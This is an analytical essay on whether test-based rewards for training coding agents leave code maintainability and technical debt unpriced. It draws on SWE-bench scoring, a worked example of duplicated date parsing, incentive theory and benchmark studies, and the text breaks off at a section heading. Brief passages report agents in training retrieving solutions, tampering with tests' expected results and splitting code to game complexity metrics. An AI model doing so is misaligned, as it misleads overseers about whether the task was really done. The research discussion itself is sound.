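# Maintainability, code duplication and technical debt as costs that task-completion rewards leave out

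## What task-completion rewards measure, and what maintainability means

Coding agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out software tasks in an existing codebase. They search and edit files, run commands and react to the output, sometimes for hours. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score (the *reward*), and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests on the finished code.

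Code in a software project needs to be maintainable as well as pass its tests. *Maintainability* is how easily someone can later read, correct and extend the code. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the agent completed the task. Training with one may worsen or improve properties of the code that don't affect the reward, and researchers disagree about which has happened to maintainability.

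### From an issue to a 1 or a 0

The usual scoring procedure comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which turned real repair work on the code-hosting site GitHub into 2,294 tasks. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before a project merges them) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests.

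Each surviving pull request supplies the text of the issue, the code just before the fix, the developers' fix, and the developers' tests. The agent gets the issue and the old code, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. It does not get the developers' tests, so people call them *hidden tests*.

Running the tests before and after the developers' own fix sorts them into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they show whether a patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times and guard behaviour that already worked. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, write the two conditions as formulas. With $S_0$ for the old code and $S_1$ for the code after the developers' fix:

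$$T^{F2P}(S_0) = \text{Fail}, \quad T^{F2P}(S_1) = \text{Pass}, \quad T^{P2P}(S_0) = T^{P2P}(S_1) = \text{Pass}$$

To score an agent, the benchmark software resets the project to the old code, installs it, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent has solved the task if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test counts as a failure. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the developers' fix changes about 15 lines, usually in one function.

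*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a patch that fixes half the bug, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else, and the lack of any usable patch all count as the same failure.

Later benchmarks have mostly kept this format. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for issues with images, and for longer and harder tasks. Scores have risen a great deal. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues first tried solved 1.96% of the tasks. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had checked.

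Du and colleagues also state the training reward formally. For a task $x$ and an attempt $\tau$,

$$r(x,\tau) = V_x(s_{T+1}) \in \{0,1\}$$

where $s_{T+1}$ is the state of the repository when the agent stops and $V_x$ is the verifier, the script that runs the tests. The attempt gets one number, once, at the end. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, which trains Alibaba's Qwen models, builds its reward for such tasks the same way, while conceding that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent".

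Some researchers have tried replacing the 1-or-0 reward with the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this sped up early learning but did not improve final performance. This reward still leaves out maintainability because it depends only on test results.

When Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, they removed tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the developers' fix, because no agent could guess the names. The remaining tests therefore call the code through entry points that existed before the fix, and any internal arrangement that produces the right behaviour scores 1. Jimenez and colleagues reasonably count this freedom as a strength, since a benchmark that required the developers' own arrangement would fail many good patches.

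### Two patches, one reward

Suppose a small accounting program already has a helper function that turns text into a date:

```python
# dates.py, already in the project
def parse_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

Suppose a monthly report crashes when a user types in a start date, because nothing converts the typed text to a date. One agent fixes the bug by calling an existing helper function that does the conversion. Another writes the same function again inside the report file.

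```python
# reuse patch, in report.py
start = parse_date(start_text)

# copy patch, in report.py
def to_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))

start = to_date(start_text)
```

Suppose the fail-to-pass test requests a report starting on 2026-03-05 and checks its rows, and 51 pass-to-pass tests cover the rest of the program. Both patches pass all 52 tests, so both get a reward of 1.

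Because the reuse patch and the copy patch earn the same reward, training reinforces them equally. Du and colleagues group several attempts at each task and train on each attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains the reuse patch, the copy patch and two failed attempts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two passing attempts each get +1 and the two failures each get −1. If all four attempts pass, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

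Six months later, the program also has to accept dates written like 2026/03/05. With the reuse patch, one edit to `parse_date` covers both invoices and reports, while the copy patch requires the same edit in two parsers. Someone who doesn't know about the second parser will change only the first, and the program will then accept slashes in invoices but crash on them in reports.

None of this can change the first reward, because the verifier ran on the repository at the end of the first task. If the rule change is also a training task, and its tests happen to include a report with slashes, an agent that misses the second parser gets a 0, while the earlier attempt that made the copy keeps its 1.

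(Copying is not always a mistake. If invoices take dates from customers and reports take them from a bank's files, the two rules may need to drift apart, and then the shared helper is what somebody has to undo.)

Tests also fall short in ways that have nothing to do with maintainability. A patch can pass and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on extra, automatically generated tests, though a difference in behaviour is not always an error. A patch can also pass by cheating. The Qwen Team found agents retrieving solution material in 4.3% of training attempts and tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.7%. The copy patch has neither fault. It does what the issue asked by ordinary means, and it would pass stricter tests too.

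### Ratings of a single change

The other common signal is a rating of the change by a person or a second model. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers on rewards for software work. They found that rewards for resolving issues are based mainly on running tests, with learned preferences in supporting roles such as ranking candidate patches, and they recommend keeping it that way.

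A rating can reflect anything visible in the change, including a pasted helper, but in practice it depends on what the rater learned to look for. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that reads an agent's whole attempt and answers yes or no. During training, it receives a reward of +1 when its answer agrees with the unit tests and −1 when it does not. A model that learned to match the tests perfectly would answer yes to both the reuse patch and the copy patch, because both pass.

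Human ratings mostly arrive fast. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and can ship an updated model as often as every five hours. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, that feedback usually comes within an hour of the suggested edit, which is far too soon to show how the code handles a rule change six months later. Users also complain mostly about code that does not work or does the wrong thing. The Qwen Team labelled user feedback across 125,528 sessions with coding agents and found that execution errors and misunderstood requests made up 77.7% of the reasons for negative reactions.

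Rewards based only on outcomes, such as tests and reactions, are common but not universal. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style. A later section takes up the harder question of how much a rater can tell about long-term cost from one change.

### Maintainability and the things people count

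The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify a product (the software architecture project arc42 reproduces the wording). Modifying covers corrections, improvements and adaptation to new requirements. The intended maintainers matter because code that is easy for the team that wrote it to modify may be hard for a newcomer, and code that suits an agent may be hard for a person. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines maintainability more plainly as how well people or agents can modify and extend the code over time.

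No instrument reads this off directly, so engineers count things in the code or in its history and treat the counts as stand-ins. (Whether the counts track real cost is a dispute of its own.)

*Duplication* is the same logic in more than one place. The logic may be copied, like the body of `to_date` above, or rewritten. For example, `datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d").date()` gives the same date as the helper for any ordinary input but shares no line with it. A tool that compares text can find the copy but will miss a rewrite like this one.

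Even copied text can be missed, depending on the counting rule. GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, has published widely cited figures on duplication. Its first report on AI assistants, *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), counts a line as copy/pasted when identical text is added to several files or functions within one commit (a saved batch of changes). GitClear's documentation sets a minimum of three locations, within one commit or neighbouring ones. The copy patch meets neither condition because it adds only one new copy of code that had long been in the project, so its lines would count as added.

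*Code churn*, in Harding and Kloster's sense, is the share of lines that somebody reverts or substantially rewrites within two weeks of committing them. A developer who sets a timeout to 30 seconds on Monday and changes it to 60 on Thursday has churned that line. O'Reilly's *Code Churn* uses an older sense that is still current, the amount of change to a component over a period. In that sense, a file with 400 changed lines in one release has high churn even if every line was right the first time. The same project can have high churn by one measure and low churn by the other.

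*Moved lines* are lines that someone cuts from one place and pastes unchanged into another. If a developer had moved `parse_date` from the invoice file to `dates.py` so that other files could use it, those lines would count as moved. Harding and Kloster read moved lines as a sign of restructuring and reuse, and a fall in them as a warning.

*Complexity metrics* count branching and nesting. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so a function with no branches scores 1 and one with a single `if` scores 2. Cognitive complexity adds a penalty for nesting, because nested logic is thought to be harder to follow. A loop followed by an `if` has a cognitive complexity of 2, and a loop with the `if` inside it has 3, though both have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. Putting these metrics in a reward encourages models to game them. Jackson and colleagues give the example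 of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to lower its score.

*Static analysis warnings* are problems that a tool reports by reading code without running it, such as a module that a file imports but never uses. Pylint, a Python tool of this kind, is one of the 12 projects that supplied SWE-bench with tasks. Neither date patch contains a branch, and a tool like Pylint would very likely report no warnings for either.

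### Technical debt

The burden that copied code leaves behind is usually called technical debt, a name that comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managers of short-term securities. A small team had developed it step by step from a working prototype, rewriting parts of it many times. The report compares this way of working to borrowing: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Time spent working with code that is not quite right is the interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

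Cunningham allows that such code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. The copy patch is in the same position, since it passed every test. In a later talk, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalls coining the metaphor to explain the team's refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. The metaphor therefore began as an argument for cleaning up, and it presents borrowing as sensible in moderation. Other writers have since stretched it. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies it well beyond first-time code and notes that the reasons for taking on debt are "not all bad".

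In the debt metaphor, a shortcut has a principal and interest. In the date example, the principal is the few minutes it takes to delete `to_date` and call the helper, and the interest is the second edit at every rule change, plus the time spent finding where to make it. Unlike a bank loan, a pasted function has no stated balance, rate or schedule, and it adds no work if the date rule never changes. The software writer Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that the metaphor also misleads teams about timing. They take shortcuts to deliver sooner, but poor internal quality starts to slow them down within weeks, and they end up delivering later than if they had taken more care.

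Pan and colleagues identify two sources of technical debt for coding agents. *Code debt* is code that passes its own tests but is harder to build on. *Inherited test failures* are tests from earlier tasks that already fail in the code a later agent starts from. The copy patch is code debt. It leads to an inherited test failure if someone adds support for slashes to only one of the two parsers, leaves the test for report dates with slashes failing, and passes the project to the next agent.

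## The view that outcome rewards leave code quality unpriced

The copy patch in the date example earned full reward and left the project with a second parser to maintain. Some researchers worry that outcome rewards do the same across many tasks and many projects. At its strongest, the worry is a chain of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The rewards that train coding agents leave out code quality. Two later sections cover possible repairs: adding maintainability to the reward, and having a reviewer score it from a single change.
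2. Training on those rewards makes the code that models write worse. The evidence comes below, and the next section gives the case that the problem is shrinking.
3. Real repositories get worse as a result. See the sections on repository trends and on studies that compare AI-adopting projects with controls.
4. Somebody pays for it later. See the section on whether duplication, churn and complexity predict maintenance cost for people, and the one on whether later agents do worse on agent-written code.

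One of these claims can be true when another is false. If training leaves code quality unchanged, agents might still add a lot of poor code to many projects because they write so much. The reward would then have failed to improve quality, but the poor code would come from something else, perhaps the code the models first learned from.

The easiest claim to support is that common rewards omit quality, because rewards for resolving issues depend mainly on whether the tests pass. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, object that such a reward "fails to capture notions of maintainability, quality and safety". GRPO is a training method that compares attempts in groups, as in the date example. Each task in the benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with one reference patch that passes the functional test but breaks a constraint from code review, and another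 that passes the test and meets the constraint.

One exception is SWE-RL, a project in the survey by Masud and colleagues. It scores a patch by how closely it resembles a reference fix, so a pasted helper function would probably lower the score.

### Workers with one measured duty

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Another is a factory worker on piece rates, who may produce more goods while taking less care of the machine. The factory case is closer to coding because a codebase is also equipment shared across tasks,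 and a reward for finished tasks does not measure damage to it.

In the simplest version, the worker divides effort between a measured duty (1) and an unmeasured duty (2). The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured performance. If the worker ends up doing some of both duties, the best bonus for the two sides together is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

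$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each duty. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly the worker's cost of extra effort on each duty rises as the worker does more of it. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which more effort on one duty raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The denominator corrects for risk, where $r$ is how much the worker dislikes risk and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. If the worker does not mind risk, $r$ is 0 and the denominator is 1.

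The best bonus for the measured duty depends on $C_{12}$, which is positive when the two duties compete for the worker's effort and negative when they help each other. Take $B_1 = B_2 = 1$, $C_{22} = 2$ and a worker who does not mind risk. The best bonus is 1 if the duties do not affect each other ($C_{12} = 0$). It falls to 0.5 at $C_{12} = 1$ and to 0 at $C_{12} = 2$, because a bonus would pull effort away from the unmeasured duty. It rises to 1.5 at $C_{12} = -1$, because paying for the measured duty then brings more of the unmeasured one as well.

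Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a plain fixed wage can be best even when measurement is good. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a home-repair contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and the job is worthless without care. If punctuality and care compete for the same attention, any bonus for punctuality reduces care to zero.

The argument for a fixed wage does not carry over to coding agents, because people do some work without a bonus, but a model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same reward. The question about $C_{12}$, whether getting the tests to pass competes with writing good code, still applies, and the answer could go either way. Searching a large project for an existing helper uses up steps that the agent could spend on the fix, but a helper that other code already relies on is less likely to contain a bug than a fresh copy.

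### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask the same question about an AI system that pursues a fixed, incomplete goal. They describe the world with $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. The system's goal includes only $J < L$ of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ rises with every attribute. Under this shared-resource condition, once the system reaches the limit $C(s) = 0$, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

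Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on some state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at the lowest value it can take. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise an attribute that is in its goal, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their running example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the squares reach that limit and the sum is 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with those two at about 7.07 and the other two at 0. The system's own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the sum the designer values falls from 20 to 14.1.

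A second theorem shows that the person's welfare can fall below any given level if some missing attribute can fall far enough and if, for every level of welfare, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, compactness here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Without that condition, a machine can pursue some incomplete goals to the limit while the person keeps returning to a decent state.

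Judging by the date example, I think the shared-resource condition fits code only partly. An agent has a limited number of steps, and reading the project competes with writing the fix. But the reuse patch is one line long and the copy patch is four, so once the agent has found the helper, the maintainable patch also takes less work. When quality uses no extra resources, the machine gains nothing by lowering it, and the proof does not apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the missing attributes stay fixed, every gain on the machine's goal is a real gain for the person. Their theorems also describe optimisation that runs to its limit, and training usually stops well short of that.

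### Unpriced is not the same as made worse

A simple model of training makes the difference exact. Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Robeyns and Aitchison use such a penalty, with a strength of $\beta = 0.001$. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model produces attempt $y$, $p(y)$ for the trained model's probability, and $R(y)$ for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

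$$\sum_y p(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum no shift of probability from one attempt to another can help. That requires $R(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ to be the same for every attempt, which gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two attempts with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If the starting model writes a patch that reuses existing code as often as one that copies it, and both pass, the trained model also writes them equally often.

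The share of copying can still change, because copies may pass more or less often than reuse does. Here is an invented example, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing:

| Attempt | Starting model | After training, β = 1 | After complete selection on passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses the helper, passes | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Reuses the helper, fails | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Copies the helper, passes | 30% | 40% | 50% |
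| Copies the helper, fails | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| **All copying** | **40%** | **45%** | **50%** |

In the starting model, three out of four copies pass, but only half of the attempts at reuse do. Selecting attempts that pass therefore removes more reuse than copying, and the copied share rises from 40% to 50%, even though the reward doesn't favour copying itself.

With the same reward, the result depends on the pass rates. If both kinds of attempt pass 60% of the time, 36% of all attempts pass with reuse and 24% pass with copying, so copying stays at 40% after complete selection. If reuse passes 75% of the time and copying 37.5%, those shares become 45% and 15%, and copying falls to 25%. The reward leaves out quality in all three cases, but quality gets worse only in the first.

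Which case is typical is a factual question about how models fail. Copying could easily pass more often when a bug is inside a shared function, because editing that function affects every caller and may break one of the roughly 51 tests that guard existing behaviour, while a fixed private copy leaves the other callers unaffected. But if the shared function already handles awkward inputs that a hurried copy would miss, reuse could pass more often.

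The formula is an idealisation that treats each task separately and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. A real model uses one set of weights for all tasks, so it can learn a habit on tasks where it raises reward and carry it over to tasks where it doesn't. Training methods also have their own biases. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of LLM-written code, describes two that favour length. Models trained to predict human preferences tend to score longer answers higher, and one version of GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Either bias might produce bloated code, but Kadam notes that the studies that found them did not examine code quality.

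### Patches that pass the tests and fail other checks

Two benchmarks measure how often code passes its tests but is poorly structured. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that can be met with a maintainable solution or a tempting shortcut. Hidden from the agents, functional tests check the behaviour and a structural check tests for the shortcut.

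In one project, the agent has to extend a function called `add` in three steps, first to whole numbers, then to two kinds of decimal number, then to very large whole numbers. A single generic definition would handle them all. Of the 23 configurations (a model, with or without an agent around it), 17 wrote a separate definition for each type, and every functional test passed. In another project, the agent has to accept filters typed as `status=open, priority=3`. The codebase already parses and validates filters, and the structural check looks at whether the agent has added a second parser. No configuration solved this project.

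Of the 483 outcomes, 175 passed both the functional tests and the structural check, and 64 passed every functional test but failed the structural check. So about 27% of the outcomes that would have earned full reward based on ordinary tests had the structural fault the project was designed to catch.

Zhu and colleagues chose projects where the shortcut is tempting, so that figure is not an estimate of how common such faults are in ordinary work. Some of the structural checks are also crude. The filter check searches for particular strings, such as the name of a standard number-parsing function, though they tuned each check against good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. Four one-line versions of `add` are also only a small burden to maintain.

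Their counts also give a rough answer to the question that the selection formula raises. Besides the 64 outcomes that failed only the structural check, about 50 failed both checks, about 152 failed only the functional tests, and the other 42 did not build. The structural check therefore failed for about 26% of the outcomes that built and 27% of those that passed the tests. If the same held among one model's attempts at one task, selecting the passing attempts would leave structural quality almost unchanged. But these totals cover very different projects and models, and could hide opposite patterns within them.

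In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract design constraints from old code-review discussions in real projects, such as a rule about which errors a function may catch. Human annotators then checked which constraints applied to which issues. The resulting dataset has 495 issues from six projects and 1,787 constraints. Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or is not covered by it. On a sample of 318 patches, human experts agreed with the vote 81% of the time.

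Three agents passed the tests on 70% to 77% of the issues from SWE-bench Verified, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. Another 21% to 24% of patches had no applicable constraint. The published table counts those that passed the tests as "passed but violated", so its figure of 42% to 45% for that category is too high. Even if every patch with no applicable constraint passed the tests, about a fifth of all patches passed while breaking a constraint.

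Some violations are bugs rather than maintainability problems. In one Django issue, a query returned duplicate rows, and an early human fix added `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests, but the developers later reverted it because it failed on PostgreSQL. An agent with Gemini 3 Pro produced the same fix and passed all the SWE-bench tests. Better tests could have caught this bug, but a rule about reusing existing functions is much harder to turn into a test.

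Yu and colleagues then tested whether passing the tests was associated with satisfying the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.12 for the seven agents, and none of the associations was statistically significant. A comparison of four models in the same agent on harder tasks also suggests a weak link. Pass rates ranged from 13% to 43%, while the share of patches that satisfied all applicable constraints ranged only from 39% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate and also satisfied the constraints most often, so there is no sign in this comparison that models pass more tests by sacrificing design quality.

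Both benchmarks are good evidence that test rewards don't account for code structure, but poor evidence that the rewards make it worse. A later section covers more evidence for the first claim, from maintainers who reject patches that pass the tests. On the second claim, the association between structure and passing the tests is near zero, which is the case where copying stays at 40%. But that association was measured in finished models, many of which had probably already been through outcome training, and it could be different in a model before that training.

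### Code before and after outcome training

There is little direct evidence that outcome training lowers code quality. Kadam's review of 628 studies found some in which reinforcement learning led models to write longer responses or exploit the tests, but none that measured either as an effect on code quality. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they set out to improve.

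The experiment by Robeyns and Aitchison comes closest to testing whether code quality falls under an outcome reward. They trained three small open models twice each, once with a reward for correct, well-formatted code and once with an added term for quality. The first reward is nearly a pure outcome reward. But their results table compares the two versions at the end of training, so it shows what the quality term adds (covered in a later section) but not whether quality fell in the models trained without it.

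Comparing successive generations of commercial models gives weaker evidence. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total, and had each agent build on its own earlier code. It measured two faults. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, with longer functions counting for more. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns.

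| Model | Stages fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Successive OpenAI models solved more tasks and wrote cleaner code. Moonshot's Kimi more than doubled its solve rate but wrote messier code, and Anthropic's Opus wrote messier code without solving more. The OpenAI results are evidence against the claim that training for task completion reliably damages code. The Kimi results could reflect such damage, but they have many other possible explanations, because developers change the training data, model size and reward all at once and seldom publish the details. The differences for Opus and Kimi are also small compared with the spread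 between problems, which is about 0.2 on both measures.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-written Python repositories and found average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, well below the scores of nearly every model. But a model's code could have been this much worse than human code before any reinforcement learning began.

Other comparisons between models are just as mixed. Kadam ran thirteen current models through the same tests and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. Kadam also cites an analysis by Sonar in which a newer model passed more Java tests than its predecessor but had more severe bugs. Kadam considers that weak evidence because Sonar sells code-analysis tools.

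A proper experiment would train a copy of a model on test results alone, then give the original and the trained copy the same unseen tasks in projects that already contain useful helpers. It would count the copied logic in every attempt, including the ones that fail. Counting only the passing patches would miss the effect in the invented example, where copies made up half of the passing attempts both before and after training but rose from 40% to 50% of all attempts.

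## The view that the cost is already covered or is shrinking

Many engineers accept that test rewards leave out code quality but doubt that this matters much. In *AI should help us produce better code*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that "Shipping worse code with agents is a choice". In his view, a team whose code is getting worse can find out which part of its process is at fault and fix it. Others expect agents to clean up old code at very little cost. Another argument is that test rewards already discourage messy code on long enough tasks, because the agent has to work with its own earlier code and a mess lowers its chance of passing.

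### Agents that build on their own code

In the date example, fixing the crash and handling slashes were separate tasks, six months apart. Suppose one long task covers both, and the tests run only at the end. An agent that pasted a second copy of the parser in the first hour has to edit both copies to handle slashes. If it misses one, reports with slashes crash, a test fails and the whole attempt gets a 0.

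On tasks like this, solutions that reuse code would pass the tests more often than solutions that copy it. Training would then make copying rarer, as in the earlier selection example, even though the reward depends only on the tests.

In DX's *AI in engineering*, a podcast about data from the second quarter of 2026, Brian Houck, a scientist at the developer-analytics company, says agents that write bloated code have to read it again in later work, which uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Houck was talking about companies' bills, but an agent in training also has a limited number of tokens, and bloat could leave it with too few to finish its task.

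The argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. The usual measure of task length is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about four working weeks in a little over seven months. Faisal also points out that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

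METR's long tasks also suit this argument because an agent's early work affects its later work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the work. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

The weakness is that the pressure stops when the *episode* ends, meaning one training attempt from its first step to its score. Suppose copying a piece of logic saves 2 hours now and costs an extra 0.5 hours at each later change to that logic. After 4 changes, the copy has cost as much as it saved, and each change after that is a loss. (All the hours in this example are invented.)

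Suppose an agent adds 40 features in one episode. If every feature changes the copied logic, a copy made during the first feature adds 39 × 0.5 = 19.5 hours of work, and only copies made near the end save time overall. If one feature in ten changes it, a copy made during the first feature roughly breaks even, because the logic changes only about 4 times before the episode ends, and every later copy saves the agent time. If the project then adds another 400 features, someone else has to handle about 40 more changes, which takes 20 extra hours.

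Time lost to messy code doesn't by itself lower an outcome reward. An agent that spends three hours struggling with its own mess and still passes gets a 1. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they can work through a lot of messy code before they fail. Even when it does make them fail, the attempt gets a single number, which provides little information about which of many early decisions caused the failure.

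It is also unclear how far a habit of tidiness learned on such tasks would carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically by software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and the harm from a copied function takes time to confirm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data on real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam's addendum responds to several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

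The horizon also measures what a finished model can do, which may not match the length of the tasks it trained on. The long-task argument fits the improvement from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5 in the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, where each agent extended its own code, but it doesn't fit Kimi's code getting messier over the same kind of test.

### Cheaper repairs

A second group of engineers accepts that agents may write messy code and expects other agents to clean it up. Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, argues that debt used to hurt because fixing it was expensive, politically difficult and almost always less urgent than something else. Graham says agents can now work through a messy area of a codebase in the background, removing duplication, simplifying functions and adding tests. The consultancy madewithlove's *Technical debt lost its excuse* similarly argues that most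 debt can be fixed "in minutes, not days".

sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted refactoring economics* quotes a February 2026 post in which Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, reports that AI made one phase of a large clean-up 5 to 7 times faster and saved an estimated 300 to 350 engineering hours. If the speed-up applied to the whole phase, AI cut the work from about 350 to 440 hours to about 50 to 90. Instacart adds that AI made some migrations feasible that had been too tedious to justify.

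That was mechanical work, with engineers making the same kind of edit in many places. The examples in *What Happens When Technical Debt Vanishes?* (2026), a thought experiment in *IEEE Software*, are mostly similar: dead feature flags (leftover switches for turning features on and off), large migrations and missing tests. Duplication is harder to remove when the second version is a rewrite, because someone first has to notice that the two pieces of code do the same job.

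Making code easier to produce also changes when it makes sense to take on technical debt. *Agents and Acquiring Debt* describes teams that quickly build several options and learn which one is best before building the robust version. This is close to Cunningham's original idea of debt.

*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* raises a more radical possibility. Maintainability has been so valuable because a team must be able to change the software safely over many years. That reason may no longer hold if a model can regenerate the whole program whenever somebody needs a new feature.

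Willison argued in a 2026 comment about human teams that rewriting a system from scratch rarely works. The old system runs the business, so people keep changing it while the replacement is being built, and they have little reason to make those changes well. If agents could rebuild a system in days, the old one would have much less time to change. But the agents would still have to read the old code to learn everything it does, including behaviour that customers rely on and no test covers, so the quality of that code would still matter.

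A milder version of the argument is that the code will be kept but agents will maintain it. In the DX podcast, Houck says that "our definition of maintainability is changing", because developers may call code maintainable when they no longer expect to maintain it themselves. The ISO definition allows for this, since it refers to the "intended maintainers". A second parser that would confuse a newcomer may not hinder an agent that can search the whole project in seconds. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), agents in the SWE-Maintain study had no measurable disadvantage on agent-written code that passed its earlier tests. A later section examines that result.

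People are still responsible for the software when it fails, though. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) agrees that creating code has become much cheaper but argues that people cannot delegate understanding it to AI, and that owning software depends on that understanding. Ewerlöf makes exceptions for proofs of concept and personal software, where nobody needs to read the code. Code that only agents can follow seems a much worse choice for a payroll system.

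### When does a copy stop paying?

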